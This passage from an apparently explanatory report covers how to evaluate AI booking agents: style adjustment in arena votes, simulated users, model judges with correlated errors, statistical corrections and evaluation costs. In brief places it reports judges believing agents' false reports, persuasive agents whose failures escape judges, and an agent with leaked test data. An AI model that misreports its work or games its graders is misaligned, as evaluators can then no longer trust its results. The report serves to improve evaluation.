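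Other evidence is more mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that length, sentiment and politeness each had only a limited influence on which answers people preferred. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), the advantage of a longer response varied with the prompt, while the value of a table depended much more on the user. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that readers tended to prefer model-polished scientific texts for clarity and excitement, but disagreed about which versions were more trustworthy. In GAUGE, clarity ratings did not track success, so they are not a safe substitute for checking the booking.

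### Adjusting for style by regression

Arenas, websites where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for one, try to remove the effect of style statistically. LMArena added length and formatting to its ranking model in 2024. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the method to about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. The model is:

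P(A wins) = σ(β<sub>A</sub> − β<sub>B</sub> + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Each β is the strength of one of the two models. Each Δ is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as the amount of bold text, measured in standard deviations. Each γ is the weight of that feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The regression estimates every β and γ together. The models are then ranked by β alone, to estimate which would win if both answers had the same style.

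An increase of one standard deviation in bold text raised the odds of winning by 19 percent. Between two equally strong models, that raises the probability of winning from 50 to about 54 percent. Adding length and vocabulary to the regression lowered this figure from 19 to 11 percent, because long answers tend to contain more bold text and the regression cannot fully separate the two effects.

Small effects like these can still rearrange a ranking. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

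The new order looks more plausible, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that it measures ability better. Across 38 models, the raw ranking correlated at 0.72 with an independent index of capabilities. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment. Stronger models may write better-organised answers, in which case the adjustment removes some of their real advantage.

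The same problem arises in evaluating booking agents. Including the departure time makes a message longer, so a regression that penalises length would take away some of the credit for including it. Regression is useful when an evaluator has only old votes, but an evaluator who controls what people see can run an experiment instead.

### Scoring the outcome from a plain form

To score the outcome, the evaluator replaces the agent's message with a standard form. The form for flight B would read "Tuesday, leaves Boston 07:00, lands in Chicago 08:45, nonstop, $320." It has the same layout for every agent, omits the agent's name, and lists any alternatives in random order. The traveller or an expert then rates the flight from the form.

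A program should fill in the form from the booking system's records. If a language model summarizes the agent's message instead, the summary may change the meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) studies this problem in scientific findings, where a paraphrase can sound more certain than the original. In a trip plan, "the museum may close early" could become "the museum closes early".

The form also presents the results, so its design needs care. Raters may give more weight to whatever comes first, and a form without arrival times would hide the problem with flight C. The evaluator can shuffle the fields for some raters to see whether the scores change.

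### Testing presentation by itself

To test presentation separately, the evaluator writes several messages about the same flights and shows each traveller one at random. One version might be a paragraph, another a table, and a third a table with a sentence about the trade-off. To test tone, the evaluator writes a separate pair of messages, such as "A is the best flight for you" and "A looks like the best flight for you". *Style over Substance?* (2026) uses this design on model reviewers, rewriting research papers to sound less confident while trying to keep the content the same.

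When a message is restyled for a test, someone has to check that only the style has changed. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), people compared 320 research ideas with restyled versions and judged that 93.1 percent kept their substance. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students checked 500 edited answers for lost facts, broken reasoning and missing points. Flight messages are easier to check because a program can confirm that every version contains the same times and prices.

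The evaluator then takes four measurements:

- **Choice quality** is the regret of the flight the traveller picks, using their own record of preferences.
- **Time taken** runs from the moment the message appears to the decision.
- **Recall errors** are wrong answers to questions such as "When does your flight leave?" after the message has gone.
- **Ratings** cover the message and the flight in separate questions.

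Recall matters most for spoken messages, because a traveller can reopen a written one. A fairer test of a written message is whether the traveller can find the departure time quickly and read it correctly. Choice quality and errors should count for more than ratings, because the drivers' ratings did not reflect their shorter bookings. An evaluator would need about 70 travellers per version, each making one choice, to detect a difference as large as that between 50 and 62 correct choices out of 68.

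### A two-by-two test

The evaluator also needs to know how far presentation distorts ratings of the flight. A two-by-two test pairs a good and a bad flight with a clear and a vague report. Suppose the consultant's meeting is across the city, so B is a good flight and C is a bad one. The clear report gives the times, stops and price. The polished but vague report says, "You're all set for Chicago! Your Tuesday morning flight is booked." Each of four groups of 50 such travellers sees one combination and rates the flight from 1 to 5. These are invented averages:

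| | Clear report | Polished but vague report | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good flight (B) | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Bad flight (C) | 2.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| **Average** | **3.2** | **4.0** | **3.6** |

A main effect is the average difference that one factor makes, and an interaction is how much that difference depends on the other factor:

- Main effect of the flight: 4.3 − 2.9 = 1.4.
- Main effect of the vague report: 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8.
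- Interaction: (4.4 − 2.0) − (4.2 − 3.8) = 2.0.

The average increase of 0.8 is misleading on its own, because the vague report lowers the good flight's rating by 0.2 and raises the bad flight's by 1.8. Travellers rate the good flight 2.4 points higher than the bad one when reports are clear, but only 0.4 points higher when they are vague.

This can reverse a ranking of agents. An agent that books the good flight 80 percent of the time and reports clearly would average 0.8 × 4.4 + 0.2 × 2.0 = 3.92, while one that books it 60 percent of the time and reports vaguely would average 0.6 × 4.2 + 0.4 × 3.8 = 4.04.

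A regression that subtracts a fixed amount for style would not correct the ratings. Taking 0.8 off both vague reports leaves the good flight at 3.4 and the bad one at 3.0, but travellers who know the details rate them 4.4 and 2.0. A fixed correction works only if the interaction is close to zero, meaning that polish adds about the same amount to every flight's rating. When the facts are obscured in the report, the evaluator has to go back to the plain form.

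If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the interaction in this example has a standard error of about 0.28, so 50 travellers per group are plenty. Reliably detecting an interaction of 0.5 would take about 125 per group. A fifth group could see a polished, complete report of C, which would show whether the polish or the missing times caused the problem.

### How many options to show, and when to ask

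Demberg and colleagues considered the details of more than two flights too much for one spoken reply, and limited replies to four sentences. When more than two flights remained, the system gave only the features that differed between them. The limit removed the summaries' significant advantage in how well users thought they understood the range of options. A screen can show more flights, but each extra one takes time to read and gives the traveller another chance to choose badly.

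Regret gives a way to decide which flights to show. With flight D, the $230 nonstop, also available, A is best for travellers who value an hour at less than $40, and B only for those who value it at more than $360. If the agent already shows A and D, adding B therefore helps very few people.

It is less clear that the agent should show even two options. Suppose again that half the travellers are $20-an-hour students and half are $200-an-hour consultants. If the agent books D for everyone, each student loses $25 and the consultants lose nothing, so the average regret is $12.50. If it shows A and D and everyone picks correctly, the regret is zero. But if everyone picks wrongly, each student loses $25 and each consultant loses $200, for an average regret of $112.50.

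Winterboer and Moore's users missed the best flight about 9 percent of the time with the summaries and 26 percent with stepwise narrowing. At those error rates, offering the choice would cost an average of about $10 with the summaries and $30 with stepwise narrowing. Asking would be barely worthwhile with the summaries, and worse than just booking D with stepwise narrowing. People probably make fewer mistakes when $200 is at stake, so these figures may overstate the cost of asking.

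Asking can be worth more when the agent is fairly sure of the answer, because its value depends on how much a wrong guess would cost as well as how likely it is. If there is a 90 percent chance that the traveller is a student, the best booking without asking is A, with an expected regret of 0.1 × $200 = $20. Asking with the clear presentation would reduce that to about $4.

The evaluator should weigh that saving against the interruption and the risk that the seat sells before the traveller replies. If the ticket is freely refundable and the traveller has agreed to such purchases, the agent can buy first and ask afterwards. When the agent asks, it should show the price and both times beside the button that approves the payment. A test can count as mistakes both questions whose answers could not have changed the booking and purchases that the traveller would have changed if the agent had asked.

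### What the plain form leaves out

An evaluation that used only the plain form would treat all messages as equally good, even though some cause travellers to miss flights. Suppose agent X chooses better flights than agent Y, with an average regret $20 lower. But X's messages make the departure time hard to find, so two more travellers in every 100 miss their flight and a meeting worth $2,000. These losses average $40 per traveller, which makes X $20 worse overall, even though it scores better on the plain form.

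The form also doesn't measure whether a message lets the traveller catch a mistake in time or suits the situation, as a short spoken reply suits someone who is driving. The evaluator can add the cost of misreadings to regret, because both are in dollars. Style ratings should be reported separately, since people may like a message they have misread.

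## Replacing people with simulated users and model judges

Asking travellers to hold conversations, answer questionnaires and choose between messages is slow and expensive, so evaluators often replace them with two language models. A simulated user plays the customer, and a model judge scores the result.

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared the cost of using people and simulated users to talk to AI assistants. With people, each conversation cost $5.33 for mathematics tutoring and $6.50 for writing a document, and lasted more than 20 minutes on average. With the best simulated users, each cost about 10 cents. A developer can also rerun simulated conversations after every change to an agent, which would be impractical with people.

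### The usual set-up

A simulated test has five parts, and each can distort the result.

| Part | In a test of the Chicago trip | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Tells the model to play a busy consultant who writes short messages | The model plays a stereotype or drifts out of the role |
| Hidden goal | Gives the meeting's address and the value of an extra hour before departure | The model reveals everything at once, or knows its wishes more exactly than a person would |
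| Conversation | The model asks for a flight and answers the agent's questions | The model is more patient and polite than a real customer |
| Transcript | Saves the messages from both sides | It omits what changed in the booking system |
| Scoring prompt | Asks the judge whether the agent met the goal | The judge rewards length or polish, or believes a false report |

The user's goal has to be hidden from the agent. Dou and colleagues point out that an agent with the same information as the user could finish the task without a conversation.

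In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues use a business trip from New York to Singapore to show how the simulated user's persona affects a conversation. Any fare above $5,000 needs a manager's approval. An expert user asks for the cheapest flight. A non-expert forgets to mention price, so a careless agent proposes a $6,000 flight and triggers the approval process, while a better agent offers the cheapest one. The judge scores each conversation by the share of checklist items it meets.

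Chong and colleagues found that switching the simulated user from an expert to a non-expert persona changed the ranking of six agents on a set of easy airline tasks. Mistral Nemo's average score fell from 0.87 to 0.49, moving it from third place to last, while GPT-5's stayed at 0.92. The model judge also sometimes gave the same transcript different scores on repeated runs.

### How simulated users differ from people

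Zhou and colleagues had 31 models play the customer in the same 165 shop and airline tasks that human participants had attempted with the same agent. The table compares GPT-4o's messages with those of the participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
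| Suggest a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

People also gave information in smaller pieces. One participant returning an air purifier identified himself with just a name and postcode and needed eight turns to finish, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences and finished in three. When the agent opened the wrong airline reservation, another participant repeated "Wrong reservation", whereas GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else to try.

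An agreeable user makes the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people and up to 77.8 percent with simulated users, and its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The rates were lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

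Simulated users can understate an agent's success rate as well as overstate it. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 shop tasks. They chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8 percent of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had never completed in simulation, and 39.0 percent of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent.

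Part of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. An agent that fails a task five times in a row may have been partly unlucky, so a fresh set of simulated runs would probably also have produced a few successes. Chance has less effect on the average success rate over all 18 tasks, which was 50 percent in simulation, because of how the researchers chose the tasks, and 45.2 percent with Americans.

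That average combines groups with very different success rates. The agent succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with speakers of Standard American English, almost exactly as the simulation predicted, but only 39.4 percent of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among participants aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1 and 33.4 percent. Testing only with simulated users would not have revealed this gap.

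Conversations with simulated users also fail for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of the failures with simulated users, but for only 24.5 percent of those with people, where the user was usually at fault. Some of those human errors may come from role-playing, because a paid participant can overlook a detail in the instructions, such as the destination, that a real traveller is less likely to forget. Even so, a developer who reads only simulated failures will see too few of the misunderstandings that real customers cause.

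Telling a model to behave more like a person does not reliably make it a more realistic simulated user. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the human 11 percent. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the human 6 percent, and the model showed less emotion than without the prompt. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

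### What happens to the ranking of agents

A simulated customer who volunteers every detail helps agents that don't ask questions more than agents that do, so it can distort the agents' ranking as well as raise their success rates.

In an invented example, one agent asks questions and another guesses. When the traveller gives all the necessary details at the start, the asking agent succeeds 85 percent of the time and the guessing agent 90 percent. When details are missing, the asking agent succeeds 75 percent of the time and the guessing agent 40 percent.

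| Who plays the traveller | Gives all details at the start | Asking agent | Guessing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated user | 90% of the time | 84% | 85% |
| Person | 30% of the time | 78% | 55% |

The simulated users rank the guessing agent slightly ahead, but people would find it much worse. The order changes when travellers give all the details more than 87.5 percent of the time. Simulated users that are too patient also distort the ranking in favour of agents that ask too many questions.

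Neither customer-service study could test whether simulated users rank agents correctly, because each paired people with only one agent. Dou and colleagues had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine assistants. They grouped the ratings by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type, then compared people's ratings with those from simulated conversations. When the simulated users had a basic prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when each simulated user had a profile of a real participant, covering traits such as message length and how they gave feedback.

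These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence for booking agents than they look. The researchers extracted each profile from that participant's real conversation, so the method needs human data first, and a profile may contain clues about how the conversation went. In document writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except for two weak ones, so the correlation there may largely come from distinguishing those two from the rest. The most useful profile for tutoring covered only how the person interacted, while the most useful one for document writing also covered their background, preferences and writing style. A profile that works for tutoring would therefore need new tests on travellers.

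An agent's score also depends on which model plays the customer. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only that model, the same agent's success rate on 115 shop tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 percent. Two agents whose scores differ by nine points may therefore be equally good if their developers used different simulated users.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing many agents with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard cases. The evaluator reports whether the agents rank the same with people as with simulated users. The human conversations used to improve a simulated user should be separate from those used to test it.

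### Trip+ and its four judges

Some travel benchmarks also use a model to judge how a trip would feel. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 153 planning conversations set in 40 Chinese cities, with 11 types of traveller. Fixed rules first check that an itinerary is feasible and meets the traveller's requests. A model judge then goes through the itinerary one activity at a time, as if it were the traveller, and gives scores from 1 to 5 for physical comfort, conditions such as weather and crowds, the schedule, the budget and the match with the traveller's preferences.

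To avoid relying on a single judge, Chen and colleagues took the median score from four small models from the Qwen, Gemini, GPT and Claude families. The median of four scores is the average of the middle two. If the models give a trip 2, 3, 3 and 5, the median is 3, and it would still be 3 if the highest score were 4.

The judges ranked the 18 models in broadly similar orders, with an average rank correlation of 0.652 between pairs of judges. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently judges distinguish between the models they score, was 0.833 (1 is perfect consistency).

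But the differences they agreed on were tiny. The 18 models' scores ran from 2.90 to 3.07 on the original five-point scale, or from 0.476 to 0.518 after conversion to a scale from 0 to 1. By contrast, the share of hard constraints that the models' plans met ranged from 46 to 90 percent.

The researchers also had people check the judges' stated reasons on 50 itineraries containing 1,825 activities. The checkers found 93.0 percent of the scores and reasons consistent with the itinerary, the traveller's profile and the scoring rules. One error was a score of 2 for an "early start" at 09:02.

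This check shows that the judges' reasons are usually sensible, but not that their scores are right. The checkers saw each score and its reason before giving an opinion, instead of rating the trips independently, and people often accept a plausible score that they would not have given themselves. None of the checkers took the trips. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that testing with real travellers is still necessary.

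### Why judges can agree and be wrong

Two judges may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and a correlation between their scores doesn't show which. For example, all four judges might give flight A a low score because they treat a 05:30 departure as unpleasant for anyone, in which case they would agree perfectly but be wrong about the student.

Adding judges can make a shared mistake harder to notice. If every pair of judges has a correlation of 0.652, the standard formula gives an alpha of 0.88 for four judges and 0.94 for eight, even if the correlation comes entirely from that mistake.

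Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared mistakes directly. Nine models from seven families answered 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

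effective judges = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1) × average error correlation] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0 percent of the questions, while the best single judge scored 71.8 percent. On a second set of questions, the best judge scored 84.2 percent and the panel 77.7 percent. An evaluator needs human verdicts to find out which judge is best. Without them, a panel is still useful, because the average judge on the first set was right only 67.5 percent of the time. An evaluator who has those verdicts can probably replace the panel with one well-chosen judge.

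### Checking a judge against people

Only human ratings can reveal how often a judge is wrong. The evaluator can collect them in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of runs from every agent, and have at least two people score each run without seeing the agent's name or the judge's verdict.
2. Measure how often the people agree with one another.
3. Compare the judge's verdicts with theirs, separately for each agent.
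4. Choose a judge from a company that did not develop any of the agents.
5. Give the judge the booking record and the fares on sale, as well as the conversation.

The sample has to be random because difficult cases make a judge look worse than it is. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, checked an automatic scorer on answers about invented films, cities and scientists. Its F1 score, which is 1 for a scorer with no false alarms or misses, was 0.669 on a sample weighted towards difficult answers and 0.916 on a balanced one. Difficult cases are still useful for finding out how a judge fails.

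Agreement between people comes first because it shows how much to expect from a model judge. Two of the travel planners who compared plans for TripScore gave the same verdict about 72 percent of the time. A judge that agreed with a typical planner 70 percent of the time would therefore do almost as well as another planner, but 70 percent would be poor for a question with a clear answer, such as whether the ticket has the right name on it.

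Evidence that judges favour their own developer's models is mixed. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4 favoured its own family on a set of chat questions, and the study of 25 customer-service agents found signs of a similar bias. Dou and colleagues found no such bias in the five judges they tested. Using a judge from another company is still an easy precaution, but it isn't possible when the comparison includes agents from every major developer. The evaluator can then use two judges and report whether the ranking depends on which one scored the runs.

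The booking record matters because the conversation alone doesn't show whether an agent's report is true. In the study of customer-service agents, the better-informed judge accepted fewer failed tasks, but its instructions were also different.

### A worked example of rater agreement

Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to check whether their participants had played the customer properly and answered the survey carefully. One of the researchers independently labelled 51 conversations.

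| | Person: fail | Person: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: fail** | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| **Judge: pass** | 2 | 34 | 36 |
| **Total** | 11 | 40 | 51 |

They agreed on 9 + 34 = 43 of the 51 conversations, or 84.3 percent. This sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 40, or 78.4 percent. Kappa, the statistic that PARADISE used to measure success, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

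- The chance that both say "pass" is (36/51) × (40/51) = 0.554.
- The chance that both say "fail" is (15/51) × (11/51) = 0.063.
- Expected agreement by chance is therefore 0.617.
- Kappa is (0.843 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617) = 0.59.

A kappa of 0.59 means the judge achieved 59 percent of the possible improvement over chance agreement. A judge that passed everything would have a kappa of 0. Only one person labelled the conversations, so the table doesn't show how well two people would have agreed, and 0.59 could be close to that level or well below it.

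The table also gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of good cases that the judge passes, here 34/40, or 85 percent. Specificity is the share of bad cases that it fails, here 9/11, or 82 percent. Because there are only 11 bad cases, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 52 to 95 percent. An evaluator who wants to know how often a judge accepts bad bookings needs a sample with plenty of them.

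### Correcting the judge's pass rate

If the evaluator knows both rates, they can estimate the true success rate from the judge's. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 passes 70 percent of an agent's bookings. The true share of good bookings is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 percent. As a check, in a set of 100 bookings with 60 good ones, the judge would pass 54 of the good ones and 16 of the 40 bad ones, for a total of 70.

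The same judge would overrate any agent with a true rate below 80 percent and underrate any agent above it. Like a faulty checking program, it would also shrink the measured gaps between agents, in this case by half.

The correction is only as reliable as the human sample behind it. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 bookings, and its error rates come from 100 others that people labeled, 60 good and 40 bad. By Lee and colleagues' formula, the 60 percent has a margin of error of about 16 points. A random sample of 100 human verdicts, without any judge, would have a margin of about 10 points, so a judge this inaccurate adds nothing. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the margin would shrink to about 6 points, and the judge would be worth using.

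The formula also assumes that each booking is either good or bad. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth and assume that people agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. This is reasonable when the question is whether the agent booked the right day. For the choice between A and B, the evaluator should compare the judge's choice with the traveller's own instead of with what most other people chose.

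### When the judge's errors differ between agents

Using one pair of error rates for every agent saves a lot of human scoring. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94, measured on 164 pairs of items, to correct GPT-5.4's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. The correction relied on the assumption that both rates were constant across the full set. That assumption is risky when comparing agents, because one agent may describe its failures more persuasively than another.

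In an invented example, two agents each succeed 60 percent of the time, and the judge correctly passes 90 percent of each agent's successes (a sensitivity of 0.9). It catches 80 percent of the plain-spoken agent's failures but only 40 percent of the persuasive agent's, so its average specificity is 0.6.

| | Plain-spoken agent | Persuasive agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
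| Judge's pass rate | 62% | 78% | 16 |
| Corrected with the average specificity | 44% | 76% | 32 |
| Corrected with each agent's own specificity | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The shared correction divides the difference between the two pass rates by 0.5, which doubles the false gap. With a less accurate judge, the divisor would be smaller and the correction would enlarge the false gap even more.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge can grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. In real data from two models answering biology questions, one judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, where 0 is no better than guessing. Applying the same correction for judge error to both models on such questions produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

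A scorer with good overall accuracy can still make more errors in some conditions than in others. In Crayton's balanced sample, the scorer had an F1 score of 0.916, but the share of acceptable answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent, depending on the wording of the user's follow-up message. Some of that range is chance, because there were only 48 answers per wording. But on 300 matched cases, one wording raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 points according to the scorer and by 2.3 points according to the reference rater, and the smaller increase could easily be zero. The reference rater was also a language model, so the experiment shows that two scorers can disagree about a comparison, but not which one was right.

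The safest approach is to have people score a random sample from each agent and adjust that agent's rate by the difference:

estimate = judge's rate on all runs + (people's rate − judge's rate) on the sample

If the judge passes 78 percent of the persuasive agent's runs, and in a sample of 100 it passes 80 while people pass 61, subtracting the 19-point difference gives an estimate of 59 percent. Fiedler found that a refined version of this method stayed reliable in simulations where the shared correction failed. In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), methods of this kind also kept the rate of false findings near the intended 5 percent when the judge was biased in various ways, such as favouring one side of a comparison.

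None of these corrections fixes errors caused by the simulated user. When people check transcripts in which a model played the traveller, they can only measure how often the agent satisfied that model. With the two invented agents above, even a perfect judge would score the guessing agent higher, at 85 percent to 84 percent. To learn that people prefer the other agent, the evaluator would need people to hold some of the conversations.

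## What an evaluation costs to build and validate in each domain

Correcting a model judge's scores requires people to judge a sample of each agent's runs. That is affordable for one kind of task, but companies sell the same agent for booking flights, ordering groceries and filing insurance claims. An evaluator who has finished the travel tests has to decide how much of the work to repeat for groceries and insurance.

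### What carries over from travel

| Cost item | What it pays for | Does it carry over to groceries or insurance claims? |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | Requests such as the one for Chicago | No, apart from the file format |
| Environment | A replica site or a frozen snapshot | Partly: the login, payment and logging software does, but the fares don't |
| Preference records | Interviews and choices that show what users want | Rarely: the value of an hour may help with delivery slots, but not with brands of coffee |
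| Checks and rubrics | Programs and criteria that score the result | Partly: "one charge, equal to the quoted price" works for groceries too |
| Human raters | Verdicts on which agent did better | The instructions do, but the verdicts don't |
| Validation of judges | Human scores that reveal a judge's errors | Only the method does |
| Agent runs | Fees for the models | No |
| Upkeep | Repairs when sites, prices or rules change | No |

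Grocery shoppers can judge a delivery themselves and order again within days, so evidence about their preferences is cheap to collect. Most of the difficulty lies in soft preferences, such as which brand to accept when the usual one has sold out. In an insurance claim, the policy largely determines the correct payment, so more of the score can come from fixed checks. But a specialist has to write those checks, and customers may never learn that a claim was worth more than they were paid.

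### How many comparisons it takes

The bill for human raters depends mainly on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. Suppose raters see two agents' results for the same request and pick the better one. If *p* is the true share of pairs in which people prefer the first agent, the evaluator needs this many pairs:

pairs = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))]² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 corresponds to at most a 5 percent risk of finding a difference between equally good agents, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. The table is based on assumptions of three raters per pair, ten minutes per rating and $50 an hour.

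| True preference | Pairs | Hours of rating | One domain | Five domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,904 | 2,452 | $122,600 | $613,000 |
| 55% | 783 | 392 | $19,600 | $98,000 |
| 60% | 194 | 97 | $4,850 | $24,250 |
| 70% | 47 | 24 | $1,175 | $5,875 |

Detecting a 60 percent preference takes a quarter as many pairs as detecting a 55 percent preference, because it is twice as far from an even split. Pairs without a preference don't count, so if a fifth of pairs produce none, the evaluator needs 979 pairs instead of 783 to detect a 55 percent preference.

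If the only aim is to rank two agents, using three raters per pair costs more in total than using one. The table counts one majority verdict per pair. If each rater prefers the first agent 55 percent of the time, 783 pairs with one rater each would be enough, at a cost of about $6,500. With three independent raters, the majority would prefer the first agent 57.5 percent of the time, so 349 pairs would be enough, but they would cost about $8,700.

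The evaluator still needs several raters on some pairs to measure rater agreement. Using one rater on all 783 pairs and two more on a random 100 would cost about $8,200.

### A budget for one domain

The budget below covers a comparison of two agents on 200 requests. The hours are invented, and so are the wages of $50 an hour for raters, users and request writers and $100 an hour for engineers and specialists. The cost of a run comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which reports a median of 44 cents per task on an airline customer-service benchmark.

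| Item | Work | Travel | Next domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 200 requests, 30 minutes each | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Environment | 400 hours, then 250 | $40,000 | $25,000 |
| Preference records | An hour with each of 200 users | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Checks and rubrics | 100 hours of writing, then 50; 200 hours of review each time | $30,000 | $25,000 |
| Human raters | 783 pairs, three raters each | $19,600 | $19,600 |
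| Validation of judges | 300 runs, two people, ten minutes each | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Agent runs | 1,566 runs at 44 cents | $700 | $700 |
| Upkeep | 100 hours a year | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | | **$120,300** | **$100,300** |

Reusing work from the first domain cuts the cost of the second by about a sixth. Five domains would cost about $521,500, so an evaluator who budgeted for travel and almost nothing for the other four would be about $400,000 short.

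The agent runs make up less than 1 percent of the total. Even at $3.61 a task, the highest figure in Ndzomga's data for that benchmark, they would cost about $5,700.

With only 200 requests, the 783 pairs include about four runs of each request. Verdicts on the same request tend to be alike, so the formula for the effective number of judges also applies here. If two verdicts on the same request have a correlation of 0.2, the 783 pairs are equivalent to about 783 / (1 + 3 × 0.2) = 489 independent ones. The smallest preference the evaluation can detect then rises from 55 percent to about 56. Accepting this small loss of sensitivity is probably better than writing 583 more requests.

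### What large evaluations have cost

Few evaluators publish how much human work went into their tests. An exception is GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work such as slide decks and spreadsheets. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Every task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average.

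Experts compared the models' work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. An expert's first grading of a task took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 in wages. Doing the task took 404 minutes, worth $361, so grading cost about a quarter as much.

Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model. At $86 each, that is about $170,000 per model. This estimate could be too high because later gradings of the same task were probably quicker, or too low because the $86 assumes median wages and they think their experts would command more.

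Flights take far less time to compare than professional reports, so ten minutes is plausible for the Chicago trip. Ten minutes may be far too little for an insurance claim with medical bills and photographs. At GDPval's $86 per comparison, 783 pairs with three raters each would cost about $202,000, ten times the budgeted figure.

All 44 occupations used the same review procedure and kind of blind comparison, but each needed its own tasks and at least five professionals from that occupation. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, which gives 45 comparisons per model in each. Even if these were independent, they would reliably detect a preference only if it were at least about 70 percent, so the results measure a model's overall standing much better than its work in one occupation.

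OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval. It agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. If guessing would produce about 50 percent agreement, the grader's margin above chance was roughly three quarters of the experts' margin. But it agreed less with experts on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and the researchers excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because it could not grade them reliably. They do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

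For HealthBench, another OpenAI evaluation from 2025, 262 physicians wrote rubrics for 5,000 health conversations. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation, and a model judge scores answers against them. If each criterion took three minutes to write and physicians were paid $100 an hour, both invented figures, the writing alone would cost about $243,000. Developers can apply the same criteria to any number of new models, whereas GDPval's experts have to read each new model's work. Rubrics therefore better suit a test that many developers will run for years, provided the criteria don't go out of date.

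The cost of running evaluations is better documented. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each. They generally ran each combination once; running everything five times to measure consistency would have cost about $200,000. Setting up one benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software that cut the work to hours.

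Kapoor and colleagues paid to run one of the ready-made agents for the airline benchmark, then discovered that it had access to leaked test data and had to discard the results.

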